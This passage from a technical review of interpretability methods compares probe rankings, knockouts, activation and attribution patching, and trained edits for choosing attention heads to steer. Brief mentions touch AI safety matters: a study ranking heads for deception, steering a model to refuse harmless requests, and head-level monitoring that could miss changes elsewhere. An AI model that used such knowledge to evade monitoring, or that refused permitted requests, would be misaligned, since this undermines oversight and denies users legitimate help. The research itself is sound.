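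Like AUROC, the score doesn't depend on the size of a head's contribution. It also doesn't use the labels once the word list is complete. In DeepSeek, the words that best described the top-ranked head for sentiment were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". Its output seems to reflect the topic of the reviews, not whether they are positive. The chosen words explained only 11.1% of the head's contributions.

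### Concept vectors in place of words

A concept vector can take the place of the vocabulary. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for heads that give a model a persona, such as humorous, evil or sycophantic. They computed the mean difference between replies with and without the persona, both for each head's contribution, $d_h$, and for the whole attention block, $D$. A head's score is

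$$s_h = d_h \cdot D$$

The scores in a layer add up to $\lVert D \rVert^2$, so each score is that head's share of the layer's total effect. Izawa and colleagues picked the layer by looking for a sharp turn in the persona's direction and confirmed their choice by steering each layer separately. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas. They call these heads Style Modulation Heads.

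In 20 of 24 tests, steering only these heads gave a better trade-off between persona and coherence than steering the residual stream, the whole attention block, or a larger set that included heads working against the persona. The tests didn't include probe-selected heads, so the result supports narrow interventions more than this way of choosing heads. Two larger models had heads like the steered ones in several layers. When Tallini and colleagues ran the method on their own tasks, its effects were mostly weak, although it beat LocUS on toxicity in DeepSeek. But Izawa and colleagues suppressed sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B with persona data from the same source, which suggests that LocUS failed there because of the set-up, not the model.

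SAMD, the method in *From Concepts to Components*, scores each head by the average cosine similarity between its contribution and a concept vector. This works for any concept that has a vector, but cosine similarity again ignores the size of the contribution. For the concept "French" in Gemma-2-2B, the top five heads were all in the later layers. Flipping the sign of their contributions cut the share of French replies to French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%, while steering with the concept vector itself lowered it to 3.98% at best. Results were weaker for "reasoning", a more abstract concept, where amplifying five heads improved performance on GSM8K by 1.6%.

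### Is it the writing that matters?

Gema and colleagues tested whether scoring heads by their contribution to the output picks more important heads than scoring them by attention weights alone. They studied retrieval, where a model has to find a fact in a long text. Their contribution score was a head's direct contribution to the answer from the relevant passage, minus its contribution from elsewhere. They disabled the top heads under each score and measured how much worse the answers got. Disabling the heads picked by the contribution score hurt the answers more in three of six models, and about equally in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 or 50 heads hurt the answers more when the heads were picked by attention weights.

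They also disabled heads that push strongly towards the right answer but do so based on other parts of the text, and this did little harm. A head can therefore contribute a lot to the right word without being important for a task.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee et al., 2026) found that selecting heads mainly limits the intervention's side effects. The paper's method makes a model follow its system prompt when a user contradicts it. It selects the heads through which the user's instruction adds more to the next token's logit than the system prompt does, then strengthens the system prompt's values in those heads and weakens the user's. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised compliance from about 7–11% to 79–86%. Editing all heads raised compliance by a further 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, but the model fell into repetition in 0.29% of its outputs, compared with 0.02%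 when only the selected heads were edited.

### Heads that act through later layers

The direct score leaves out everything that later layers do with a head's contribution. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in what the later layers add to the stream for a small change in the stream itself. The full sensitivity of the logit is then

$$g = W_O^\top (I + J)^\top u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the direct score drops $J$. Suppose that a shift in one head has no direct effect on the logit, but a later MLP responds by adding 3 to it. The score is 0 and the true effect is 3. If another shift adds 1 directly and a later layer takes away 0.9, the score is 1 and the true effect is 0.1.

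Some heads in real models affect the output mainly through later components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in maths, finds that some late heads in Gemma contribute nothing directly to the choice of sign, yet switching them off changes the model's preference because they act through MLPs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that one head in Chinchilla influences multiple-choice answers mostly through later heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and across the 45 components with the highest direct effects, the total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat".

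Direct scores also favour late layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) separated the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small from effects that pass through other heads. It found large direct effects in only a few heads in the final layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured the bias for individual channels in a model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

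The late band that *COMPASS* selects could partly reflect this bias. *COMPASS* checked this choice by steering, but every band it tried ended at the last layer, so the check couldn't reveal useful heads in the middle of the model. Gema and colleagues did find that activation patching also pointed to the upper layers in two models, but only two or three of the top ten heads were the same under both methods.

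### Behaviours without words of their own

All scores based on the vocabulary require knowing in advance which words go with the behaviour. This is easy for toxicity, sentiment or the language of a reply, because these behaviours are largely a matter of which words are used. Tallini and colleagues say the main limitation of LocUS is that the property has to show up as a difference in wording. *COMPASS* avoids a word list by using the first token of the answer, but that token depends on the prompt, and the method needs answers that a grader can mark right or wrong.

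A word list can capture flattery, which has typical words, but often can't capture giving up a correct answer, because the words that change are the answers themselves. When Genadi and colleagues' model switches its answer from humans to *Stegosaurus*, the relevant tokens are specific to that question. A list built from many such dialogues would mostly pick out heads that write apologies.

Scoring heads by what they write towards the output can worsen the effect of a confound in the dataset. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the intervention followed the answer letters more than their meaning. A head that writes the letter A whenever A is correct would get a very high direct score on such data, because the score measures that token.

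## Do probe rankings agree with what happens when heads are switched off or patched?

Researchers can measure each head's causal effect by changing the heads' outputs one at a time and recording what happens to the answer. Neither probe scores nor direct contributions measure this effect. Ranking the heads by it gives a causal ranking to compare with the probe ranking.

### Knockout, activation patching and attribution patching

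The measurement needs a single number for the behaviour. A common choice compares two fixed replies to the same prompt, $r^+$, which shows the behaviour, and $r^-$, which doesn't:

$$M = \log p(r^+ \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(r^- \mid \text{prompt})$$

The model doesn't write anything here. The researcher feeds it each reply and adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens.

A **knockout** sets the head output $o$ to zero, or to its average, and measures the change in $M$:

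$$E_{\text{knockout}} = M(o \leftarrow 0) - M(o)$$

Switching off a head requires zeroing its output before the output projection mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output after the projection. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects from this program had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of correct knockouts, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

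**Activation patching** uses a second prompt that calls for the opposite behaviour. The researcher stores the head's output on that prompt, $o'$, and puts it in place of $o$ in the first run:

$$E_{\text{patch}} = M(o \leftarrow o') - M(o)$$

Knockouts and patches can rank heads very differently. Suppose one head outputs 0 when the user asks for prose and 5 when the user asks for verse, and later layers turn the 5 into rhymes. Knocking it out on a prose prompt has no effect, because its output is already 0, but patching in the 5 from a verse prompt moves the model towards verse. Another head outputs 5 in both cases, and the model needs it to write grammatical sentences. Knocking it out could do a lot of damage, but patching has no effect because it replaces 5 with 5.

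Patching is also closer to steering, because replacing $o$ with $o'$ is the same as adding $o' - o$. The average of $o' - o$ over many prompt pairs is the mean difference between the two sets of outputs, so activation patching is much like testing the intervention on one head at a time.

These trial runs are expensive, since each head needs its own run on every example. For 100 prompt pairs and the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B, that makes 102,400 patched runs. **Attribution patching** estimates the same effects from a gradient:

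$$\hat{E}_{\text{patch}} = \nabla_o M \cdot (o' - o)$$

The gradient $\nabla_o M$ is the sensitivity $g$ from the earlier formula for the effect of steering, with $M$ in place of the logit. Unlike the direct scores that *COMPASS* and LocUS use, it includes how later layers respond to a small change in $o$. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every head at once with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, or 200 forward and 100 backward passes in the example above. Probe ranking also needs a forward pass for each text, so attribution patching doesn't take much more compute.

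The order of the subtraction matters because reversing it flips the sign of every score and ranks the heads that most oppose the change first. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, print the difference as original minus contrast. This is probably a misprint, since the heads they chose by attribution worked as well as those they chose by patching. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which ranks heads for their role in deception, correctly subtracts each head's output in the deceptive text from its output in the honest one, and takes the gradient on the deceptive text.

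### Errors in the gradient estimate

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but a patch can be large. For example, a later neuron might add 4 to $M$ for each unit of a head's output above 1. If the output starts at 0, the gradient and the attribution score are both zero, but patching the output to 2 would raise $M$ by 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two simple completion tasks and 53% on recalling facts. The rank correlation between attribution and true patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across models and tasks. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

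Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network bends in response to the patch. Zhang and Wang therefore add a second-order term,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(o' - o)^\top H\,(o' - o)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the head output. This moved the misjudged GPT-2 head up to 12th place. The size of the term relative to the first estimate also shows which scores to distrust. Correcting only the flagged components kept 97% of the improvement at 28% of the cost in one test.

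Other work has found similar problems elsewhere in the network. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution misses many important queries and keys, because the softmax barely responds to small changes once a head attends almost entirely to one token. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and found that attribution explained only 27% of the variation in true patching effects. However, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found largely the same top heads with attribution as with patching. Selecting heads to steer requires only a good list of top heads, so attribution can be useful even when its individual scores are inaccurate.

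### Heads for secure code

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared a probe ranking directly with a knockout ranking. They studied five kinds of security flaw in Python programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder
- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser
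- code injection, which lets a user's input run as part of the program
- missing checks on security certificates
- unsafe deserialisation, in which loading a data file can run code hidden inside it

For each programming task, Yan and Yao sampled ten programs from an ordinary prompt and ten from a prompt that also asked for something insecure, such as skipping input validation. They labelled the programs safe or vulnerable using CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known flaws, and built 9,342 pairs of one safe and one vulnerable program. In 4,260 pairs, both programs came from the same ordinary prompt, and they used these pairs for the probes and the steering directions. In the other 5,082, the vulnerable program came from the insecure prompt, and they used these pairs only for knockouts.

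The probes used each head's output averaged over all tokens of the program. How well they detected a flaw depended heavily on its type. For certificate checks, 960 of the 1,024 heads reached an accuracy of 65%, but none did for path traversal.

Each knockout set a head's output to zero at every token of the program, and its effect was measured as the shift in the model's preference between the safe program and the vulnerable one. Only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes for each type of flaw were tested. Within this group, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and knockout effect ranged from −0.072 to +0.023, and none of the five values was statistically significant. The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy, depending on the flaw, so a top-48 list would have missed it for every flaw.

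### What the near-zero correlation can show

This is the most direct evidence so far that readable heads and influential heads are different, but Yan and Yao knocked out only the 256 heads ranked highest by the probes, so the correlation doesn't cover the other 768. Those heads may have little influence, in which case the probe ranking was a useful first filter, or some of them may matter more than any head in the top 256.

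Leaving out most of the range also shrinks a correlation. If probe accuracy and causal effect were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.24 over all 1,024 heads, the correlation within the top quarter would be about 0.12. A sample of 256 unrelated pairs would show a correlation at least that far from zero about 5% of the time. A single near-zero result therefore can't rule out a modest relation across the whole model, though five such results make one less likely.

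The sign of the effects is a bigger problem. Knocking out an influential head can make the model prefer the safe program either less or more, but Yan and Yao correlated probe rank with the signed effect. Even if the probes had ranked the heads perfectly by the size of their effects, with positive and negative effects equally common throughout the ranking, the correlation would have been about zero. Correlating probe rank with the absolute effect would have been a better test of whether probes find influential heads.

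The probe rank of the most influential head avoids this problem, but it gives only five data points. If probe rank and influence were unrelated, all five heads would rank 64th or lower about a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with no relation and is evidence against a strong one.

The two rankings also came from partly different data, since the knockouts included programs written under an instruction to be insecure and the probe data did not. For path traversal, the probes were so inaccurate that much of their ranking may be noise, which would weaken any correlation with the knockout ranking.

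Some evidence from units smaller than heads supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a sum of a few active "features". Removing the direction of a truth probe changed a model's answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe had about a third of that effect, while removing 16 features that were both aligned and strongly active had two thirds. Yet removing the best-aligned features changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the second set.

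*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found an even sharper contrast in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing features that contributed only to a probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing features that contributed only to the output changed all of them. The paper had sorted the features by their estimated influence on the probe and on the output, so this result mainly confirms that the estimates were right. But it also shows that a model can contain many features that affect a probe but not the answer.

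Unusual attention is no better as a sign of a head's influence. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most when a model became sycophantic barely changed the output.

### Steering towards secure code

Yan and Yao then steered both sets of heads along their mean-difference directions and tested the model on 274 new programming questions. The joint score in the table is the share of programs that were correct multiplied by the share without the flaw. GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs were correct.

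| Flaw | Vulnerable: no steering | Vulnerable: probe heads | Vulnerable: knockout heads | Joint: no steering | Joint: probe heads | Joint: knockout heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
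| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| Average | 41.9% | 33.1% | 21.1% | 32.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

Steering the knockout heads left fewer vulnerable programs than steering the probe heads for all five flaws, although both methods did worse than no steering for certificate checks. On average, steering the knockout heads lowered the vulnerability rate by 20.8 percentage points, and steering the probe heads lowered it by 8.8. The difference is 12.0 points, but the paper's introduction reports 14.6.

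The probe heads had a higher joint score than the knockout heads for three of the five flaws, but the average score was the same for both. Steering the knockout heads often broke the programs. For code injection, it lowered the share of correct programs from 25.5% to 9.8%. An incorrect program may have fewer places for a flaw, so part of the security gain may be a side effect of worse code.

Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the steering strength on the same questions they used for the table, picking whichever of 20 combinations had the best joint score. They say these results show what the method can do, not how it would perform in practice. With 51 to 70 questions per flaw, small differences mean little. For unsafe deserialisation, the gap between the two selections is two programs out of 51.

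More than half of the average gap comes from cross-site scripting, where 27 programs were vulnerable with probe heads and 9 with knockout heads. The steering strength chosen for the probe heads there was 1, the lowest available. Stronger steering of the same heads might have removed more flaws but reduced correctness more, and the table doesn't show that trade-off.

The knockout heads came from the top 256 of the probe ranking, so the experiment compares the very top of the probe list with heads that the knockout selected from further down the same list. For cross-site scripting, adding the knockout step clearly helped. A fair test of probes against knockouts would start from all 1,024 heads and include random heads, for which the paper reports no effect but gives no numbers.

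The best results came from DuoSteer, which adds a second vector for correctness. This vector's direction comes from about 400 pairs per flaw in which both programs are safe but only one is correct, and it is applied to heads chosen by a separate knockout ranking. DuoSteer eliminated unsafe deserialisation in the test and raised correctness from 58.8% to 94.1%. For cross-site scripting, it reduced vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 3.9%, but correctness fell from 90.2% to 82.3%. For path traversal, its joint score was lower than without steering. In Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, it improved the joint score for all five flaws. DuoSteer was not tested on probe-ranked heads, so its success may come more from the second vector than from the choice of heads.

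### Generative Causal Mediation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared more ways of choosing heads, using behaviours that span a whole reply. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), scores each head by how much it shifts the probability of one full reply relative to another. They tested it on making a model refuse harmless requests, be more critical of work the user says they love, and answer in verse. For each task, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "prose" and "verse".

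One study ranked the heads of three models, Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, by activation patching, attribution patching and knockouts, and compared these rankings with those from linear probes and with random selection. It tested each ranking with three steering methods. One adds the mean difference, another overwrites the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts, and the third, ReFT, uses a trained vector. Llama-3.1-70B judged the replies, and a reply counted as a success only if it got top marks for showing the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

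The table shows success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, ten steering strengths, and twelve head counts, from 1% of the heads to all of them. The first three rows are calculated from the results for each combination.

| Steering | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Linear probes | Knockouts | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
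| Overwriting with average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Attribution patching selected heads as well as activation patching did, so the errors in its gradient estimate hardly mattered. When the intervention added the mean difference, both methods did much better than the probes, and activation patching did better in eight of nine cases. With the other two kinds of steering, there was almost no gap. Across all 27 combinations, probe-selected heads did better than patching-selected heads in six and equally well in three.

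Selecting heads by knockout gave the worst results overall, but it beat selecting them by probe when steering used the mean difference. Knockouts on the original prompt find the heads that sustain the original behaviour. They can miss a head that has an effect only when the prompt includes a request for verse, and that head may be the best one to steer.

In every combination of model and task except refusal in SOLAR, steering at most 5% of the heads, chosen by a causal ranking, succeeded at least 80% of the time in some setting. For refusal in Qwen, the highest success rate from steering 5% of the heads was 90% when they were chosen by activation patching, 68% when chosen at random and 56% when chosen by probes.

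Random heads did as well as selected ones when more heads were steered. With 10% of Qwen's heads, the best success rates for refusal were 88% with activation patching, 34% with probes and 94% with random heads. Results with random heads were also erratic. For verse, success jumped from 0% with 5% of the heads to 98% with 6%, so a single random draw can decide the result. Steering all of Qwen's heads at a low strength succeeded at least 94% of the time on every task. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that precise steering may not be necessary for these simple behaviours.

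The probes had several disadvantages in this comparison. If each probe's dataset consisted of the 50 pairs, the 4:1 split left about 20 examples for validation, so accuracy moved in steps of five points. On 20 balanced examples, a probe that guesses at random gets at least 75% right about one time in fifty. Verse and prose are easy to tell apart, so many heads may have tied near 100%, which would make their order arbitrary. The probes read the heads at the end of the finished reply, while the intervention acted on the tokens of the prompt. Probes trained on more data from the tokens where steering happens could have produced a better ranking.

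The comparison also used the same 50 prompts for ranking, computing the vectors and testing. On new datasets, the best causal selections succeeded 10% to 30% of the time at reducing sycophancy, 40% to 80% at refusal and 20% to 80% at verse. That test didn't include the probes, so it's unclear whether the causal rankings would still outperform the probe rankings there.

### Zeroing and the normalisation step

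A causal ranking has its own sources of error. If a head never outputs zero in ordinary use, setting its output to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which may account for part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one such effect to the normalisation step before the unembedding matrix, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow.

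If $S$ is the divisor before the knockout and $S'$ the divisor after it, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, in a model where nothing else responds. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.2, and the knockout makes the divisor 2% smaller, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second takes away 0.204. The head contributed to the right answer, but its knockout effect is almost zero.

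In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing its output reduced the divisor every time. Replacing the output with its average did so 98.75% of the time, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text did so 90.66% of the time. Zeroing a head that supports the correct token can even raise that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not zeroing the head's output or keeping the divisor fixed when doing so.

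### Self-repair

Later parts of the model can also make up for a missing head, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that another layer compensated when whole attention layers were removed. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measure it as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

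The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. On average, the normalisation step restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They found that small groups of neurons did some of the remaining repair. When they removed one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the layer often made up for at least a tenth of the loss.

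The effect of self-repair on steering depends on how the repair happens. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Knocking out the head removes both changes, so the logit falls by 0.3. If the neuron responds in proportion, a shift that doubles the head's contribution also raises the logit by only 0.3. The knockout effect then correctly estimates the size of the steering effect, while the head's direct contribution overestimates it.

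If a backup head takes over only when the first head is missing, knocking out the first head may have no effect, even though increasing its output could still change the answer. In GPT-2 small, when researchers remove the three heads that copy a name into the answer, backup heads start copying it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two other heads that normally suppress such predictions.

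Patching one head at a time has the same weakness. Gema and colleagues found several first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B that scored highly on contribution to the answer but not on patching. They suggest that parallel paths replaced the lost contribution, although the contribution score could also be inaccurate for these heads.

Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to do limited harm to a search for important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they should stay near the top even if a knockout captures only part of their effect. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misranked, and a list of 32 or 48 heads includes many of them.

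### Damage to other tasks

A head can have a large causal effect on a behaviour because the model needs it for almost everything. Huang knocked out each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a task in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. He selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. The ranking hardly changed between the two sets, with a correlation of 0.974. On the new examples, knocking out one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

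The effect was real and repeatable, but four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread to many abilities. Huang therefore measured their effect on addition problems too. The heads affected copying more than addition, by 0.139, but random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large 7.8% of the time. In a larger repeat, the gap shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27.4% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference between the tasks was clear.

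GPT-2 got none of the addition problems right, so accuracy couldn't have shown any damage there. On the copying task it was 99.5% accurate, and intervening on a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang used log-probabilities for this reason. $M$ uses the difference between two log-probabilities, so general damage cancels out if it affects both replies equally. It doesn't cancel out if it affects one reply more because that reply is more complicated, as a program with proper security checks might be.

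Patching allows a more specific control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, patches in head outputs from a prompt with the right rule and the right tokens. It compares the effect with that of patching in outputs from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and with that of patching the same number of random heads. The effect counts as evidence for the selected heads only if it is larger than both.

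*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) divides its prompt pairs into three sets to keep tuning and testing separate. It patches the attention of all 1,152 heads one at a time on the first set, uses the second to choose how many heads to patch together, and tests the final selection once on the third, alongside an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

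## If steering the selected heads works, does that show they were the right ones?

Using Li and colleagues' set-up, Wang and Veitch found that even when altering the top-ranked heads makes the model more truthful, researchers can't conclude from this that those heads encode truthfulness.

### Selected and random heads in Alpaca-7B

Wang and Veitch trained probes on Alpaca-7B with questions from TruthfulQA and kept the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. They then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, gave each random head its own mean-difference vector, and tested each set at a range of steering strengths.

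Steering the probe-selected heads gave clearly higher true\*informative scores than steering random sets of heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering the random sets often made no noticeable difference to truthfulness. This is the best evidence that Li and colleagues' ranking selects heads better than random choice does.

The p-value is smaller than 16 random sets can support on their own. If the selected set were no better than the random ones, it would still come first by chance 1 time in 17, or about 6%. Getting a much smaller value requires assuming how the random scores are distributed, or counting several scores from one set as separate evidence.

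Wang and Veitch point out that the random heads may also have had noisier steering vectors, since mean differences are unreliable at heads with inaccurate probes. With 1,500 examples per class and equal noise in all 128 dimensions, the estimated mean difference at a head with an AUROC of 0.90 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the true one. The similarity would fall to about 0.66 at an AUROC of 0.60 and about 0.17 at 0.52. Noisy vectors, rather than the heads' locations, may therefore explain why steering the random heads failed.

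### An edit trained for its location

To give every set of heads its best chance, Wang and Veitch replaced the mean differences with trained vectors. They turned the TruthfulQA answers into 6,560 training pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$. Using IPO, a method for training a model on preferences between answers, they minimised

$$\left(\Delta M - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

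averaged over the pairs. Here $M = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$, the same kind of measure as in activation patching, and $\Delta M$ is its change from the original model. The constant $\tau$ sets the target. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, and at 0.1 the training aims to make the odds of the true answer over the false one about 150 times larger.

The edit itself is a rank-one change to each layer's output projection, which means that it can only add multiples of a single vector to the residual stream. For a set $S$ of chosen heads, it adds

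$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_O^{h}\, b_h$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, joined end to end, and $a$ and $b_h$ are trained. The vector $b_h$ takes the place of the steering vector for head $h$. The number $a \cdot o$ takes the place of the fixed steering strength, so the push now depends on the text. To restrict the edit to the chosen heads, Wang and Veitch kept $b_h$ at zero for all the others.

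They first trained the edit on all heads to estimate the best possible result. They describe this as finetuning the entire model, although it changes only the output projections. This edit gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, far better than Inference-Time Intervention (ITI).

Training only the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well, but training random sets of heads often worked just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that the selected heads are special. The same random sets had done poorly with mean differences. Overlap with the selected heads can't explain their success under training, because each random set contains an average of only 0.25 selected heads.

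Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. The edits to five of these heads matched the best possible result, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

Five out of 24 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 42%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would mean about 70 to 430 heads would each work alone. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head still matters when the edit uses only one. A head can work without high probe accuracy, but the experiment doesn't rule out that high accuracy helps, because five heads picked at random would include none of the top 48 almost 80% of the time.

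### Useful for the shift, weak as evidence of location

Probe ranking did help the simple shift. Someone who plans to steer with mean differences has good reason to prefer heads where the mean difference is large and well estimated. Zhan and colleagues call head selection a critical factor, and their results fit this pattern. Better heads improved ITI much more than they improved LoFiT, which trains its vectors.

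Successfully steering the selected heads doesn't show that truthfulness is located in them. Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of "localised". In the weak sense, a behaviour is localised wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit trivially shows localisation. The strong sense requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. The difference matters for monitoring a model by watching a few heads, because a change elsewhere could make the model less truthful without involving those heads.

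With trained edits, the probe-selected heads kept only one small advantage over random heads: slightly better multiple-choice scores, with a smaller gap than under ITI. These scores depend on the probabilities of fixed answers, which the model might never write itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it generates, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence.

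Wang and Veitch restrict which heads the edit changes but not which heads determine its strength, $a \cdot o$, because $a$ covers every head in the layer. A random head that contains no information about truth can therefore be steered by an amount computed from other heads that do. The result shows that many heads can carry the edit into the residual stream, but not that they all contain the information that sets its strength. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant could replace $a \cdot o$, but they kept $a \cdot o$ because it comes closer to the best possible edit. Limiting $a$ to the chosen heads as well would be a stricter test.

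### Installing a behaviour

A defender of the selected heads can reply that a trained edit may install a behaviour instead of using one the model already has. Even for a single head, training adjusts 4,224 numbers, using labelled pairs that indicate which answers to favour.

The geometry makes this plausible. In Alpaca-7B, a head can write to 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. If those dimensions were random, they would contain on average 1/32 of the squared length of any useful direction. The head could then push the stream one unit along that direction by adding a vector about 5.7 units long. Most of that vector would point in other directions, which does little harm if later layers ignore it.

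If the reply is right, the random heads' success shows only that training can create the behaviour even at random heads, and truthfulness could still be located mainly in the probe-selected heads. But training might have created the behaviour at the probe-selected heads too, so Wang and Veitch's main claim, that a successful edit is little or no evidence for a location, still holds. The experiment doesn't give enough support for their further suggestion that truthfulness doesn't appear to be localisable.

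A mean-difference shift is less able to introduce new behavior, because it isn't trained on the model's answers. Its success is therefore somewhat better evidence that later layers respond to the head's normal output. But Li and colleagues used shifts so large that they may make a head affect the answer in a way it never does on ordinary text.

### Facts edited where they aren't stored

The same problem had already come up in research on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the layers that carry a fact are also the best ones to edit. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the MLP outputs of a few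 layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one. The more the probability recovers, the more those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the tracing effect on its own explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the figure only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

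ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But with four editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers carry. The mismatch between where information is and where an edit works also appears with causal tracing, which, unlike a probe, measures an effect on the model's output.

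### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an edit can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. They studied patches that replace an activation along only one direction.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the text, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the model's answer if it moved, but it is 0 on all ordinary text, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction dormant. Text A gives (1, 0) and text B gives (−1, 0). A researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal between the two directions, which replaces B's projection of −0.71 with A's 0.71. This adds (1, 1) to B's output, making it (0, 1). The model's answer changes as if the feature had switched, but the change comes entirely from the second number, which doesn't track the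 feature.

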